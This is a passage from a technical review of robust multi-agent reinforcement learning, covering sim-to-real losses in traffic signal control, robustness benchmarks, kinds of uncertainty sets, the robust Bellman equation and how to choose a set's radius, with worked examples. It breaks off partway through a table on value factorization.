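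### Traffic signals in rain and snow

Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation*, trained teams of three and sixteen traffic signals in the CityFlow simulator, then moved them to the SUMO simulator with bad weather added. Each signal observed the number of vehicles on its own lanes and learned from its own reward, so these teams had neither the common reward nor the centralized training of methods such as QMIX.

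The weather changed how the cars moved. In training they accelerated at 2.0 metres per second squared and braked at 4.5. In rain these values fell to 0.75 and 3.5, and in snow to 0.5 and 1.5, with a delay of up to half a second before a stationary car set off. A car in snow therefore needed 20 seconds to reach 10 metres per second, compared with 5 in training. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

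| Network and weather | Trained team, nominal model | Trained team, at deployment | Best adapted team, at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 signals, rain | 121 | 310 | 263 |
| 3 signals, snow | 121 | 473 | 456 |
| 16 signals, rain | 327 | 486 | 467 |
| 16 signals, snow | 327 | 593 | 566 |

On the small network, travel time rose to more than 2.5 times its nominal value in rain and almost 4 times in snow, and 23% fewer vehicles completed their trips in snow.

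The last column shows the closest available results to those of a policy trained for the new conditions. Turnau and colleagues used data from SUMO to correct the behaviour of CityFlow and then trained the signals further. In the small network, this recovered 47 of the 189 seconds lost to rain, but only 17 of the 352 lost to snow. In the large network, it recovered 19 of 158 for rain and 27 of 266 for snow. These amounts give an approximate lower bound on the regret, but they are slightly high because Turnau and colleagues picked the best stage of each adapted training run by its results in SUMO.

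Most of the drop remains unexplained. Cars that accelerate at a quarter of the usual rate will be slow under any signal plan, but without a team trained from scratch in the bad weather for comparison, it is unclear how much of the drop this accounts for. The simulator also changed along with the weather, so some of the loss may come from differences between CityFlow and SUMO that would exist even in dry conditions.

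A later benchmark, *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), removes that second problem. It first adjusted the vehicle settings until a controller trained in CityFlow achieved nearly the same travel time and throughput in SUMO. It then introduced changes one at a time, on ten networks from five real locations in the United States, Germany and China.

All four kinds of change (to sensors, the execution of actions, traffic dynamics and the reward) made the transferred controllers perform worse. The largest losses occurred when the controllers chose a signal setting every 10 seconds but each choice took effect only after 20 to 60 seconds. Faulty sensors and changes in dynamics, such as heavily loaded vehicles, rain or snow, did less damage. Restrictions on the order of the signal phases were among the least damaging changes.

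Al Rafi and colleagues trained a policy directly on the new conditions only for the changed reward. That policy outperformed the transferred controller on every network and setting, so the regret was always positive. For delay, two methods that predict the traffic at the moment an action will take effect removed most of the loss, so most of it was avoidable. For dynamics, the adapted controllers recovered less of the loss and did so unreliably, so the comparison does not show how much of it was regret. Each measured gap comes from a single run, and Al Rafi and colleagues scored each controller by its five best checkpoints so that any remaining gap would be hard to dismiss.

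### Eighteen tasks and thirteen disturbances

Li and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks in their 82,620 experiments. In six tasks, two robot hands push, catch or stack objects, and in another six, small drones fly in formation or around obstacles. Three more involve traffic signals on a street grid or a line of cars keeping their distance. In the remaining three, between 6 and 38 agents regulate the voltage of a power grid. Li and colleagues call these real-world environments because they are based on real robots or real data, but the tests ran in simulation.

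Li and colleagues trained 3,060 teams, one for each combination of 18 tasks, 34 training configurations and five random seeds, and ran 27 tests on each team. One test had no disturbance. Thirteen measured robustness, meaning performance while a disturbance was active. The other thirteen measured what they call resilience, meaning performance in a new, undisturbed episode that began from the state in which a disturbance had left the team. All the teams trained without disturbances, and their policies stayed fixed after training.

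Of the 13 disturbances, six corrupt what agents observe, six alter what they do, and only one changes the environment. The observation and action disturbances are either small and applied to every agent or larger and applied to a single agent. To test the environment change, Li and colleagues set a range for each of several parameters, sampled 50 episodes with values drawn uniformly from those ranges, and recorded the team's worst result.

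| System | Changes to physical behaviour | Changes to scoring or starting conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Size and density of obstacles | Reward for collisions, length of the episode |
| Power grid | Solar output and demand, 0.7 to 1.3 times normal | Voltage limits, weight on reactive power |
| Robot hands | Scale of movement from one state to the next | Starting position, reward for rotation |
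| Traffic | Top speed of 25 to 35 m/s, acceleration of 2 to 3 m/s² | Initial traffic density |

The right-hand column complicates the result, because a higher collision penalty lowers a team's return even if the team flies exactly as before. The test therefore mixes errors in the transition model with changes in reward and starting state.

Taking the worst of 50 episodes distorts the results in two further ways. Even if no parameter changed, the lowest of 50 returns would fall below the average, by about 2.2 standard deviations if returns were normally distributed. But 50 random draws are unlikely to include the worst conditions in the ranges. The drone tasks have nine listed parameters. If each has a harder and an easier half, the chance that any of the 50 draws puts all nine in the harder half is about 9%.

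#### Good cooperation and robustness

Li and colleagues found that the teams that perform best without disturbances largely also perform best under mild ones. The correlation between performance with and without disturbances weakens as the disturbances do more damage, and this trend is strong (r = 0.85, p < 0.001). An engineer who expects mild disturbances can therefore choose a team by its return without disturbances, but that return is a poor guide to performance under severe ones.

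According to the appendix, when the environment changed, the trend with severity was almost perfectly linear for robustness (r = 0.99) and strong for resilience (r = 0.85), but neither was statistically significant. The reason may be that each trend was fitted to only three points, one for each learning algorithm, since with three points even r = 0.99 gives a p-value of about 0.09. The correlation between undisturbed performance and performance in the changed environment was significant, at more than 0.88 for robustness and 0.95 for resilience.

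That correlation describes how the teams rank but does not measure how much return they lose. It would be perfect even if every team lost half its return in the new environment. Some of it may also be trivial, because a configuration that barely learns the task will score badly in any environment. Li and colleagues do not report raw performance drops for each task under environment change, and they trained no teams for the new conditions, so regret cannot be calculated from their results.

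The effects can be unpredictable. In one example from Li and colleagues, an unfamiliar starting position hurt two drones' performance more than a visibly harder course did. The drones had to reach the same goal, and with more and larger obstacles they still arrived, with minor collisions. But when they started close to the goal in the original environment, a seemingly easier task, one drone accelerated too fast, overshot and had to turn back, and the pair struggled to settle at the goal. The same thing happened in repeated runs. In training, the drones had always approached from further away.

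#### Robustness to one disturbance and not another

Li and colleagues tested whether robustness to one disturbance carries over to others by correlating the teams' scores under every pair of disturbances. Scores under two kinds of observation error tended to rise and fall together, as did scores under two kinds of altered action. Correlations between observation, action and environment disturbances were significantly lower. Li and colleagues conclude that each kind of disturbance needs its own test.

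They call the three kinds "uncorrelated" in their heading, but the evidence shows only a lower correlation, which need not be zero. The statistics also imply 156 correlations, although 13 disturbances form only 78 distinct pairs. If they counted every pair twice, the corrected p-value would be about 0.01 instead of below 0.001, so the finding would still be statistically significant.

The number of disturbed agents also mattered, since a team that withstood small errors in all its agents could fail when one agent had a large error. This second result is weaker (p < 0.05) and might not remain significant after the same correction, but it fits the earlier beam example, in which a fault in one robot does more harm than a fault that stops both.

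The learning algorithm MADDPG, which adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, was more robust when Li and colleagues altered actions, while MAPPO and a related method, HAPPO, were more robust to corrupted observations. None of the three was clearly the most robust overall.

### Which failures come from coordination

A single agent would also suffer many of these losses. Slow cars lengthen journeys through an isolated junction too, and an agent that memorised a sequence of moves would fail on a changed map, as a blind StarCraft team would.

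The benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues allows a rough check of whether coordination is the main problem, because each of its five locations has one network with a single signal and another with several. The losses roughly followed congestion, whereas a coordination problem should have made them largest in the networks with several signals. The two largest losses were in Bullhead City, on a network with one signal and a network with three. The smallest was at a single junction in Ingolstadt, which had the least traffic. Vehicles in a larger network also pass more signals, so their delays would tend to add up even without a failure of coordination. In the results of Turnau and colleagues, too, the three-signal network lost more time than the sixteen-signal one in both kinds of weather. Neither comparison is controlled, because the networks differ in layout and demand as well as in size.

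The construction robots are a different case. A robot working alone could take longer over each move and still end up where it expected. Uneven timing causes trouble only when several robots move at once and one acts while another is halfway through a turn. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the gap as unique to multi-robot work. However, they did not test a robot by itself, and their second simulator also replaced discrete moves with continuous motion. Even if the gap is unique to multi-robot work, separate histories probably did not cause it, because each robot observes the positions of all the robots and building parts, and a central computer trained in the same simulator would have faced the same unfamiliar half-finished moves.

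Failures of coordination alone are clearest when the environment stays the same. In a cooperative cooking game described in *OvercookedV2* (2025), agents that had trained together scored 154 on one layout. Agents from different training runs, which had different habits of coordination, averaged −55 together on the same layout, with wide variation between pairings. Model error could do similar harm if it made familiar teammates behave in unfamiliar ways, but this experiment did not test that because the kitchen stayed the same. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) tests agents with new partners in five unseen kitchens, so it cannot separate the effect of the layout from that of the partner.

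Turnau and colleagues observed something close to a cascade while correcting the simulator. Their method replaces a signal's action in CityFlow with one that should produce the traffic expected in SUMO, assuming that the neighbouring signals keep their original actions. If the method replaces a neighbour's action at the same moment, both corrections rest on a false assumption, and the error can spread from signal to signal. On the three-signal network in rain, travel time was 261 seconds when each action was replaced with probability 0.2, 282 seconds at 0.5 and 298 seconds at 0.8, close to the uncorrected team's 310 seconds. Inaccurate predictions could also explain part of this increase, since replacing more actions relies on more predictions.

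Researchers could measure how much of a loss comes from agents acting separately by exposing a central controller to the same change and comparing its loss with the team's, as in the beam example. The traffic and construction robot studies do not include such a controller, and neither do the 82,620 experiments.

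## Uncertainty sets around the nominal model

Engineers usually know only that the deployment model lies somewhere near the nominal model P0. Robust training therefore replaces the single model with an uncertainty set, which contains P0 and the models around it that the engineers consider plausible. The robust value of a joint policy π is its lowest expected return R(π, P) over all models P in the set. The goal of robust training is to find the joint policy with the highest robust value.

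Researchers often describe this as a game against an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the worst model in the set. The adversary is fictitious, and the method does not assume that the real environment is hostile.

### A guaranteed minimum return

The argument for using a set assumes that nobody knows the deployment model in advance, but that the engineers can give a credible limit on how far it lies from P0. If the set contains every model within that limit, the team's return at deployment cannot be lower than its return on the worst model in the set. This worst-case return, the robust value, is therefore a guaranteed minimum, and the policy with the highest robust value has the best guarantee.

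Suppose the engineers of the two beam-lifting robots trust that each move fails with a probability between 0 and 0.05. The robots may then agree in advance to wait a few extra steps before lifting, which gives them time to retry failed moves, but each step of waiting reduces the team's reward by 0.5.

| Steps waited | Expected reward, no slipping | Expected reward, slip probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
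| 0 | 10.00 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 9.50 | 8.22 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 8.85 |
| 3 | 8.50 | 8.49 |

All four policies do worst at the highest slip probability in the range, so the right-hand column gives their robust values. Waiting two steps is the robust choice. Compared with not waiting, it scores 1 point less if the floor is perfect and 6.36 points more if the floor is as bad as the engineers feared.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but the degree of ignorance varies. If the engineers thought every slip probability from 0 to 0.05 equally likely, waiting one step would earn more on average than waiting two (9.05 versus 8.96). Choosing by the worst case makes most sense when nobody can assign probabilities to the models, or when avoiding one bad outcome matters more than a slightly better average.

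The second premise matters most because the guarantee does not cover models outside the set. If the true slip probability were 0.20, waiting two steps would earn only 3.74, far below the guaranteed 8.85. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) considers a set built from random data, which may not contain the true model. If the procedure for building the set captures the true model 95% of the time, the robust policy achieves its computed robust value with a probability of at least 95%.

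The third premise holds because the lowest return in a set is no higher than any other return in it. This is true for every policy, including one trained only on P0, so robust training raises a guarantee that every policy already has. Finding the worst model can still be difficult, because testing only the two ends of a range can miss it. If the slip probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst value for robots that do not wait would be about 0.20, where they lose 3.33 on average. On an even more slippery floor, both robots tend to miss the lift, which carries no penalty.

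### Five kinds of set

Most sets limit the model separately for each state and joint action. Let p0 be the nominal probabilities of the next states, p another candidate distribution, and ρ the radius. The example below has three possible next states, worth 10, 6 and 0 to the team, with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which give an average value of 7.4. The last column shows how far an adversary can lower that average with ρ = 0.1.

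| Set | Which distributions p it contains | Worst average |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | p = (1 − ρ)p0 + ρν, for any distribution ν | 6.66 |
| Total variation | No event's probability differs from its nominal value by more than ρ | 6.40 |
| Kullback-Leibler | Σ p log(p/p0) ≤ ρ | 5.91 |
| Wasserstein | Probability moves an average distance of at most ρ | 6.80 |
| Finite-group | All mixtures of a few known distributions | 6.60 |

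In a contamination set, the nominal model applies with probability 1 − ρ, and anything may happen with probability ρ. In the second case, the adversary sends the team to the worst state, so with ρ = 0.1 the average is 0.9 × 7.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.66.

With total variation, the adversary may move probability 0.1 from any outcomes to any others. It moves all 0.1 from the best state to the worst, which leaves probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and an average of 6.4. Every contamination set lies inside the total variation set of the same radius, but the reverse is not true, because under contamination no outcome can lose more than a fraction ρ of its nominal probability. If an outcome has a nominal probability of 0.10 and a true probability of 0.05, the total variation distance may be only 0.05, but a contamination set needs a radius of at least 0.5 to include the true model.

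The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and nominal probabilities. The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the state's value rises, which here gives probabilities of about 0.33, 0.44 and 0.23. Its total variation distance from the nominal distribution is 0.17, so a radius of 0.1 allows different amounts of change in the two sets. An outcome that is impossible in the nominal model, such as a wheel slipping in a simulator where wheels never slip, also stays impossible in every model of a Kullback-Leibler set, whatever the radius.

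A Wasserstein set accounts for how far apart the states are. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Suppose the three states are positions along a line, one metre apart, in order of value. With a radius of 0.1 metres, the adversary does the most damage by moving probability 0.1 from the middle state to the worst, which loses 6 points of value per metre. Moving it from the best state to the worst would lose 10 points over two metres, or only 5 per metre. The worst-case value is therefore 7.4 − 0.6 = 6.8.

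A finite-group set contains every mixture of several known models that the engineers list, and it has no radius. In the table, the only alternative to p0 has probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The average for a mixture lies between the averages for its parts, so the worst case is always one of the listed models. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025) use this fact in a simulated Amazon warehouse, where agents for different destinations share a limited number of sorting chutes. They divide four years of package arrivals into 21 groups by week of the year and train against the worst group. At each step they take the lowest expected reward across the groups, but this minimum excludes the transition to the next state, so their set covers only part of the effect of a change in demand.

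### The robust Bellman equation

In single-agent theory, a decision problem with such a set is called a robust Markov decision process. Grand-Clément traces the idea to 1973, though the field became active only in the mid-2000s. For a general set, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. The best policy may also need memory, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013.

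One of Grand-Clément's examples shows why memory helps. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1, the other to a bad state worth 0, and both states lead back to the start. The uncertainty set contains two models, which differ in which action is good. An agent without memory can do no better than toss a coin every time, which gives a robust value of 2.37 with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent with memory tosses a coin once, sees the result and chooses correctly from then on, for a robust value of 4.29. An agent that knew the right action from the beginning would get 4.74.

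Massas and Indelman (2026) recount in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* that Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, made the general problem manageable in 2005 by restricting the kind of set. Their sets are rectangular, which means the adversary chooses the next-state distribution for each state and joint action independently of its other choices. Later researchers extended robust models to several agents. Qu and colleagues list work on games from 2011 onwards and a 2010 method for cooperative teams with limited communication during execution. Their own method is for teams that do not communicate.

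For a rectangular set, the highest robust value satisfies an equation that looks one step ahead:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The minimum is over the distributions that the set allows for this state s and joint action a, the sum is over next states s′, and the maximum is over the next joint action a′. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, which is the basis of most value-based learning. Suppose the immediate reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the next states are the three in the table. The ordinary equation gives 1 + 0.9 × 7.4 = 7.66. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the robust equation gives 1 + 0.9 × 6.4 = 6.76.

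A program solves the equation by starting with a guess for every Q(s, a) and sweeping repeatedly through all the states and joint actions, each time putting the current values into the right-hand side to get new ones. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge on a single solution. With the building's discount factor of about 0.997, halving the error can take 200 sweeps. When the values come from neural networks, as in the methods of Qu and colleagues, the right-hand side serves as the training target instead.

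Rectangularity makes this possible because it lets the program solve many small minimizations instead of one enormous one. In the example with three next states, finding the adversary's best move took one line of arithmetic. Rectangularity also means that the agent needs no randomness or memory, provided it sees the full state. Because the equation assumes the worst case at every step, the guarantee still holds if the model changes during use, as long as the model stays within the set. For example, the guarantee covers a heat pump that slowly wears out if the set includes the pump's final condition.

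Qu and colleagues prove that if the test model is in the set, the robust values are no higher than the true optimal values on that model. This theorem concerns the best policy for the test model, but the owners of a team want a guarantee for the policy they have trained. For rectangular sets, the same bound holds for the trained policy, because Grand-Clément shows that the value is the same whether the policy or the worst model is chosen first. However, the guarantee applies to exact solutions of the equation, and a neural network only approximates one.

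Grand-Clément proves that if the equation works for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting state, then the uncertainty set is rectangular, or becomes rectangular once all mixtures of its models are added.

### An adversary with too much freedom

Rectangularity lets the adversary combine errors that would never occur together. In Grand-Clément's example, one of two actions is good, and the two possible models differ on which. A rectangular set that contains both models must also contain one in which both actions are bad, because it allows each action's behavior to come from a different model. This lowers the robust value from 4.29 to 0. An agent trained on this set has no reason to prefer either action, although a single trial would have revealed the good one.

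The beam is a milder case. The engineers had in mind one unknown slip probability, the same for both robots at every step. A rectangular adversary knows where both robots are and can choose a new probability between 0 and 0.05 for each robot at each step. Against robots that do not wait, its best plan is to use 0.05 until one slips, then switch to 0 so that the other is sure to arrive and tip the beam. This lowers the robust value from 2.49 to 2.08, although a real floor does not become less slippery for one robot because the other has fallen behind.

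The extra pessimism is harmless here. With one step of waiting the robust value drops by 0.01, and with two or three steps it stays the same to two decimal places, so waiting two steps is still the best choice. The guarantee also holds, as Massas and Indelman point out, because adding impossible combinations to the set cannot raise the robust value. But the pessimism can change which policy looks best, as it does for the agent with two actions, and make the team give up return for protection it doesn't need.

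Qu and colleagues give the adversary even more freedom by defining their set separately for every joint history and joint action. Taken literally, this definition lets two identical rooms warm at different rates on identical afternoons because of what happened that morning. They largely avoid this problem by assuming that the agents' observations together reveal the full state, so the history adds no information.

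### Sets that keep errors together

The obvious alternative is a non-rectangular set that links the errors as they are linked in reality. The original beam problem used such a set, with one slip probability for everything, and a few lines of calculation solved it. The same approach works for any simulator with a few uncertain settings, because engineers can run each candidate policy across a grid of values. But the grid grows quickly as settings are added. Ten values for each of the nine drone parameters in the experiments by Li and colleagues would make a billion combinations, and finding the best policy is harder than testing a given one.

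Another option is to build the transition probabilities from shared parts. In what Grand-Clément calls an r-rectangular set, every next-state distribution is a mixture, with known weights, of r distributions called factors. Only the factors are uncertain, so an error in one affects every state and joint action that uses it. This seems closer to how a wrong weather model would affect a building.

Finding the worst case for a fixed policy is still NP-hard in general, even with a single factor. It becomes tractable when the reward depends only on the current state and joint action, as it does in the building. But Grand-Clément also proves that, in this case, a policy without memory has exactly the same robust value as it would with the smallest rectangular set containing the original one. Sharing factors makes the worst case no less pessimistic here because a factor that leads to low-value states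 is bad for the team wherever it appears, so an adversary would gain nothing by varying it from place to place.

Massas and Indelman evaluate a given policy rather than search for one. Their method samples a tree of possible futures, finds the worst case over the uncertainty set for the futures in the tree, and bounds how much the missing futures could add. Suppose ten steps remain, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If the probabilities of still being inside the tree sum to at least 9.2 over those steps under every model in the set, the missing futures can add at most 0.8 to the value. The bounds hold for any uncertainty set and tighten as the tree grows. However, computing them requires solving the worst-case problem on the tree, which can itself be difficult, and Massas and Indelman developed the method for a single agent that sees the full state.

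Together, these results suggest that engineers can train several policies against rectangular sets, where training is practical, and then choose among them by testing each one on a smaller set that preserves the relationships between errors.

### Contamination and the discount factor

Contamination sets have a peculiarity that makes them very easy to use and casts doubt on what they achieve. At every state and joint action, the adversary sends the team to the worst state with probability ρ. If m is the value of that state, the robust equation becomes

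Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(1 − ρ) Σ P0(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + γρm

Qu and colleagues remove the last term by assuming a fail state, in which the team stays forever and earns nothing. If no state is worse, m is zero. This leaves the ordinary Bellman equation for the nominal model, with the discount factor γ replaced by γ(1 − ρ). Training against a contamination set is then the same as training on P0 alone with less weight on future rewards.

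A discount factor of γ has the same effect as a probability of 1 − γ, at each step, that the task ends with no further reward. Grand-Clément notes that this was the original meaning of discounting in the 1950s. Contamination can be understood as adding a further chance that the task ends.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly measures how many steps ahead a policy looks. Qu and colleagues chose γ to make this horizon 288 steps, which is one day in the building. Even a modest radius for the uncertainty set shortens the horizon greatly.

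| Radius ρ | Discount factor γ(1 − ρ) | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9965 | 288 steps, or 24 hours |
| 0.001 | 0.9955 | 224 steps, or about 19 hours |
| 0.01 | 0.9866 | 74 steps, or about 6 hours |
| 0.1 | 0.8969 | 10 steps, or about 50 minutes |

At a radius of 0.1, the team has little reason to warm a cold building two hours before people arrive. Planning less far ahead may well help when the model's long-range predictions are poor. But it treats all predictions alike and gives the team no particular reason to avoid situations where a model error would do the most harm.

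The derivation also needs the fail state to be the worst state. Qu and colleagues call the fail-state assumption mild, since a robot that has fallen over and cannot get up is a natural example. Robust Sparse Sampling, a 2026 planning method that Massas and Indelman describe, makes the worst-state condition explicit by also requiring that rewards are never negative. In the building, rewards are never positive, so a state that earned zero forever would be the best state, not the worst.

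The term γρm is the same for every state and joint action, so it adds the same amount to every reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For choosing a policy, contamination is therefore equivalent to a lower discount factor, whether or not a fail state exists.

Leaving out the last term can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose a team in the building earns −3 at every step, for a total of −3 × 288 = −864. At a radius of 0.1, the calculation without the last term gives a guaranteed minimum of about −29, but a guaranteed minimum cannot be higher than the −864 the team earns on the nominal model. Correcting the calculation requires the value of the worst state. If that state earns −10 at every step, its value is −2,880, and the correct robust value is about −2,812. This guarantee is valid but nearly useless, because the worst possible total is −2,880. Qu and colleagues do not mention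 adjusting the rewards to make the lowest value zero, so the values their networks learned for the building may not be lower bounds, though the policies could still be the right ones for the set.

The guarantee is low because the uncertainty set includes behavior that few buildings would show in any climate. An adversary that can send the team to the worst state with probability 0.1 at every five-minute step will almost certainly do so at least once in a 288-step day.

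### Choosing the radius

An uncertainty set's radius should be just large enough to include the deployment model. When the nominal model comes from logged data, statistical methods can provide this radius.

Suppose engineers have n independent observations of what followed a certain state and joint action, with k possible next states. Take any one event, such as the room getting colder. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its observed frequency exceeds its true probability by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). The total variation distance is the largest such excess over all events. With k next states there are 2^k − 2 events to consider, leaving out the impossible one and the certain one. Adding up their chances gives

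Pr(distance ≥ t) ≤ (2^k − 2) exp(−2nt²).

With 10 next states, 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t ≈ 0.07. Four times as much data would halve t.

That radius applies to only one pair of state and joint action. For a 95% chance that the set contains the true model at all of 1,000 such pairs, the radius has to rise to about 0.09, and the engineers need a million observations. The data shortage is much worse for teams, because a building with ten zones and five heating levels per zone has nearly ten million joint actions in every state, and most of them will never appear in the logs.

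Even 0.07 is a large radius for a long task. A contamination set of that radius, which is smaller than the total variation set the data require, shortens the building's effective horizon from 288 steps to 14. Keeping half of the horizon would require a radius of about 0.0035, and therefore about 400,000 observations of each state and joint action.

The number of agents also affects the radius directly. If wheels slip independently on 1% of real steps but never in the simulator, a contamination set needs a radius of about 0.10 to include the real floor for ten robots, and 0.63 for a hundred. With the building's discount factor, the effective horizon would be about ten steps for ten robots and less than two for a hundred. Because a single radius covers the whole team, a set that allows for one robot slipping must also allow for all of them failing at once.

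#### Samples from a simulator

These formulas apply only to observations of the real system. A simulator can produce a million samples for each state and joint action, which gives a radius of about 0.002. But those samples come from P0, so the radius measures how well the team's program has learned the simulator. It doesn't measure the distance between the simulator and reality, and more samples won't reveal effects that the simulator omits, such as wheel slip.

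Engineers have to get that distance from another source. Sometimes they can measure the extremes, for instance by timing the robots on the driest and wettest floors they are likely to meet. Sometimes they can use past variation, as Liu and colleagues do when they assume that future demand will resemble a mixture of the patterns in their records. Qu and colleagues say that the radius for their building should in theory come from an estimate of the model's uncertainty, but in practice they trained on Tucson's climate and picked the radius that worked well in Tampa and Honolulu.

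That is a sensible way to tune a training method, but it makes the radius a setting that engineers adjust until the results are good, like the learning rate. The radius no longer limits the distance to the deployment model, so the second premise of the argument has no support and the guarantee does not follow.

An imprecise radius does not always change the choice of policy. In the beam example, waiting two steps is the robust choice for any upper limit on the slip probability from about 0.03 to 0.08. Engineers who set the limit at 0.05 would pick the same policy if the correct limit were 0.04 or 0.07, though its guarantee would change.

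#### Shifts that a small radius cannot reach

Some changes fall outside any uncertainty set with a small radius. Suppose that in the nominal model a room reaches 20.0 degrees at the next step with probability 0.98, and 19.5 or 20.5 degrees with probability 0.01 each. At deployment each outcome is half a degree warmer, so the room reaches 20.5 degrees with probability 0.98, and 20.0 or 21.0 degrees with probability 0.01 each. Most occupants would barely notice the difference, but the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.98. A contamination set would need a radius of 1, the maximum, because 19.5 degrees is no longer possible. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the deployment distribution from the nominal one is infinite, because 21.0 degrees was impossible in the nominal model.

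The more predictable a system is, the less the two distributions overlap after a small shift. Simulators of physical systems are often nearly deterministic, so the sets that are easiest to compute with are poorly suited to the errors that engineers worry about most.

A Wasserstein set handles the shift easily, since its distance here is exactly half a degree. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) uses a set based on the same idea for single simulated robots. Whenever the robot's learned model predicts a next state, the program shifts the prediction a short distance in the direction that lowers its estimated value the most. The radius is then a distance between states, which an engineer can judge more easily than a difference in probabilities. The method works on an already trained agent, so the owners can change the radius later.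 However, it loses the formal guarantee, because the program estimates the damage with values learned on the nominal model.

The designer also has to define distance from the nominal model. In a building, this means deciding how many degrees in one zone count as much as a given change in sunlight or in the number of occupants. A poor choice will make the adversary focus on the wrong errors.

Qu and colleagues use contamination and total variation sets in their building experiments. Outdoor temperature changes differently in New York than in Tucson, so the same state will rarely lead to the same next temperature in both cities. A set with a small radius around the Tucson model therefore almost certainly excludes New York, which means the robustness guarantee does not apply there. Any benefit of robust training for a team in New York has to be established by testing.

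## Each agent's worst case and the team's worst case

The robust value in the last section is defined for the team as a whole. Because the team has one reward, the worst model in the uncertainty set is the same for every agent. Most of the theory of robust multi-agent learning began with agents that have different rewards, each guarding against its own worst model. If team members each guard against their own worst model using the values they learned by factorization, they can choose a joint action with a lower worst-case value than others available to them.

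### Games in which each agent has its own worst model

In a Markov game, several agents act in a shared environment, each with its own reward. Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall introduced a robust version in 2011. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) credits them with proving that it has equilibria. In the robust version, each agent judges a joint policy by its own lowest expected return over an uncertainty set. At a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise that worst-case return by changing its policy alone.

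*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the uncertainty as an extra player, called nature, that works against every agent. Nature has a separate policy for each agent, so two agents may be preparing for different worlds at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues' definition covers uncertainty in both rewards and transitions, but their algorithms and tests address only rewards. In one test, three agents had to cover three landmarks while random noise disturbed their rewards. Without noise, robust and ordinary agents both succeeded almost every time, and with heavy noise the robust agents succeeded far more often. In a competitive game with a single opponent, the robust agent did worse without noise, holding its target for only about 5 steps per episode compared with about 17 for the ordinary agent. With noise, the robust agent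 did better, at about 10 steps compared with 6 at the lowest noise level and 5 compared with 1.4 at the highest. The transition model never changed, so these tests provide no evidence about the kind of mismatch a building team meets in a new city.

Shi and colleagues put the uncertainty in the transitions and give each agent its own radius. Each agent faces a separate adversary, so a game with n agents has 2n players. Roch and Wang (2026) explain in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* that these adversaries usually choose different models because the agents' rewards differ. The model that hurts one agent most may benefit another.

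A game that is zero-sum under every model may not be zero-sum when each player considers their own worst case. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and on heads the first player receives 1 from the second. The first player's worst case is a probability of 0.4, for an expected gain of 0.4. The second player's is 0.6, for an expected loss of 0.6. The two worst-case values add up to −0.2, so the classical theory of zero-sum games, which relies on one player's gain being the other's loss, no longer applies. Roch and Wang also prove that some robust games have no equilibrium in policies that stay fixed over time if the players care about their long-run average reward.

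If both players instead earn 1 on heads, they have the same worst case, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.4. In general, agents that share a reward and an uncertainty set also share a worst model. If they all see the full state as well, the robust game becomes one robust decision problem for the team.

The agents need to share an uncertainty set as well as a reward. In the two-depot example, A is worth 1, B is worth 20 with probability p, and the agents earn nothing unless they meet. Suppose the nominal p is 0.06, agent 1 has a radius of 0, and agent 2 has a radius of 0.02. Agent 1 values meeting at B at 1.2, while agent 2 allows for p = 0.04 and values it at 0.8. If each goes to the depot it values more, they miss each other and earn nothing. Rival firms can reasonably choose their own levels of caution, but when teammates do so, they can disagree about which outcome is better even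 though they share a reward.

### Two cautious agents and the wrong joint action

Value factorization raises a different problem, even when the agents share a reward and a set. Each agent has its own function Q_i, and Qu and colleagues show with an example that having each agent use the lowest value of its Q_i over the set can fail to make the team robust.

Two agents each choose once between two actions, and the team then keeps earning the reward of the state it reaches. The joint action (2,1) means that agent 1 takes action 2 and agent 2 takes action 1. The uncertainty set contains two models, P1 and P2.

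| Joint action | Value under P1 | Value under P2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (1,2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (2,1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (2,2) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The models differ only in what follows the joint actions (1,2) and (2,1). Under P1, (1,2) always leads to a state worth 0.4 and (2,1) always leads to a state worth 1.0. Under P2, each can lead to either state, and the better state follows (1,2) with probability 2/3 and (2,1) with probability 1/3.

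A team trained on P1 picks (2,1) because it is worth 1.0 under P1, but its value falls to 0.6 if P2 is true. The robust choices are (1,1) and (2,2), which are worth 0.7 under both models.

Both models have exact additive factorizations, with these individual values:

| | P1 | P2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, action 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
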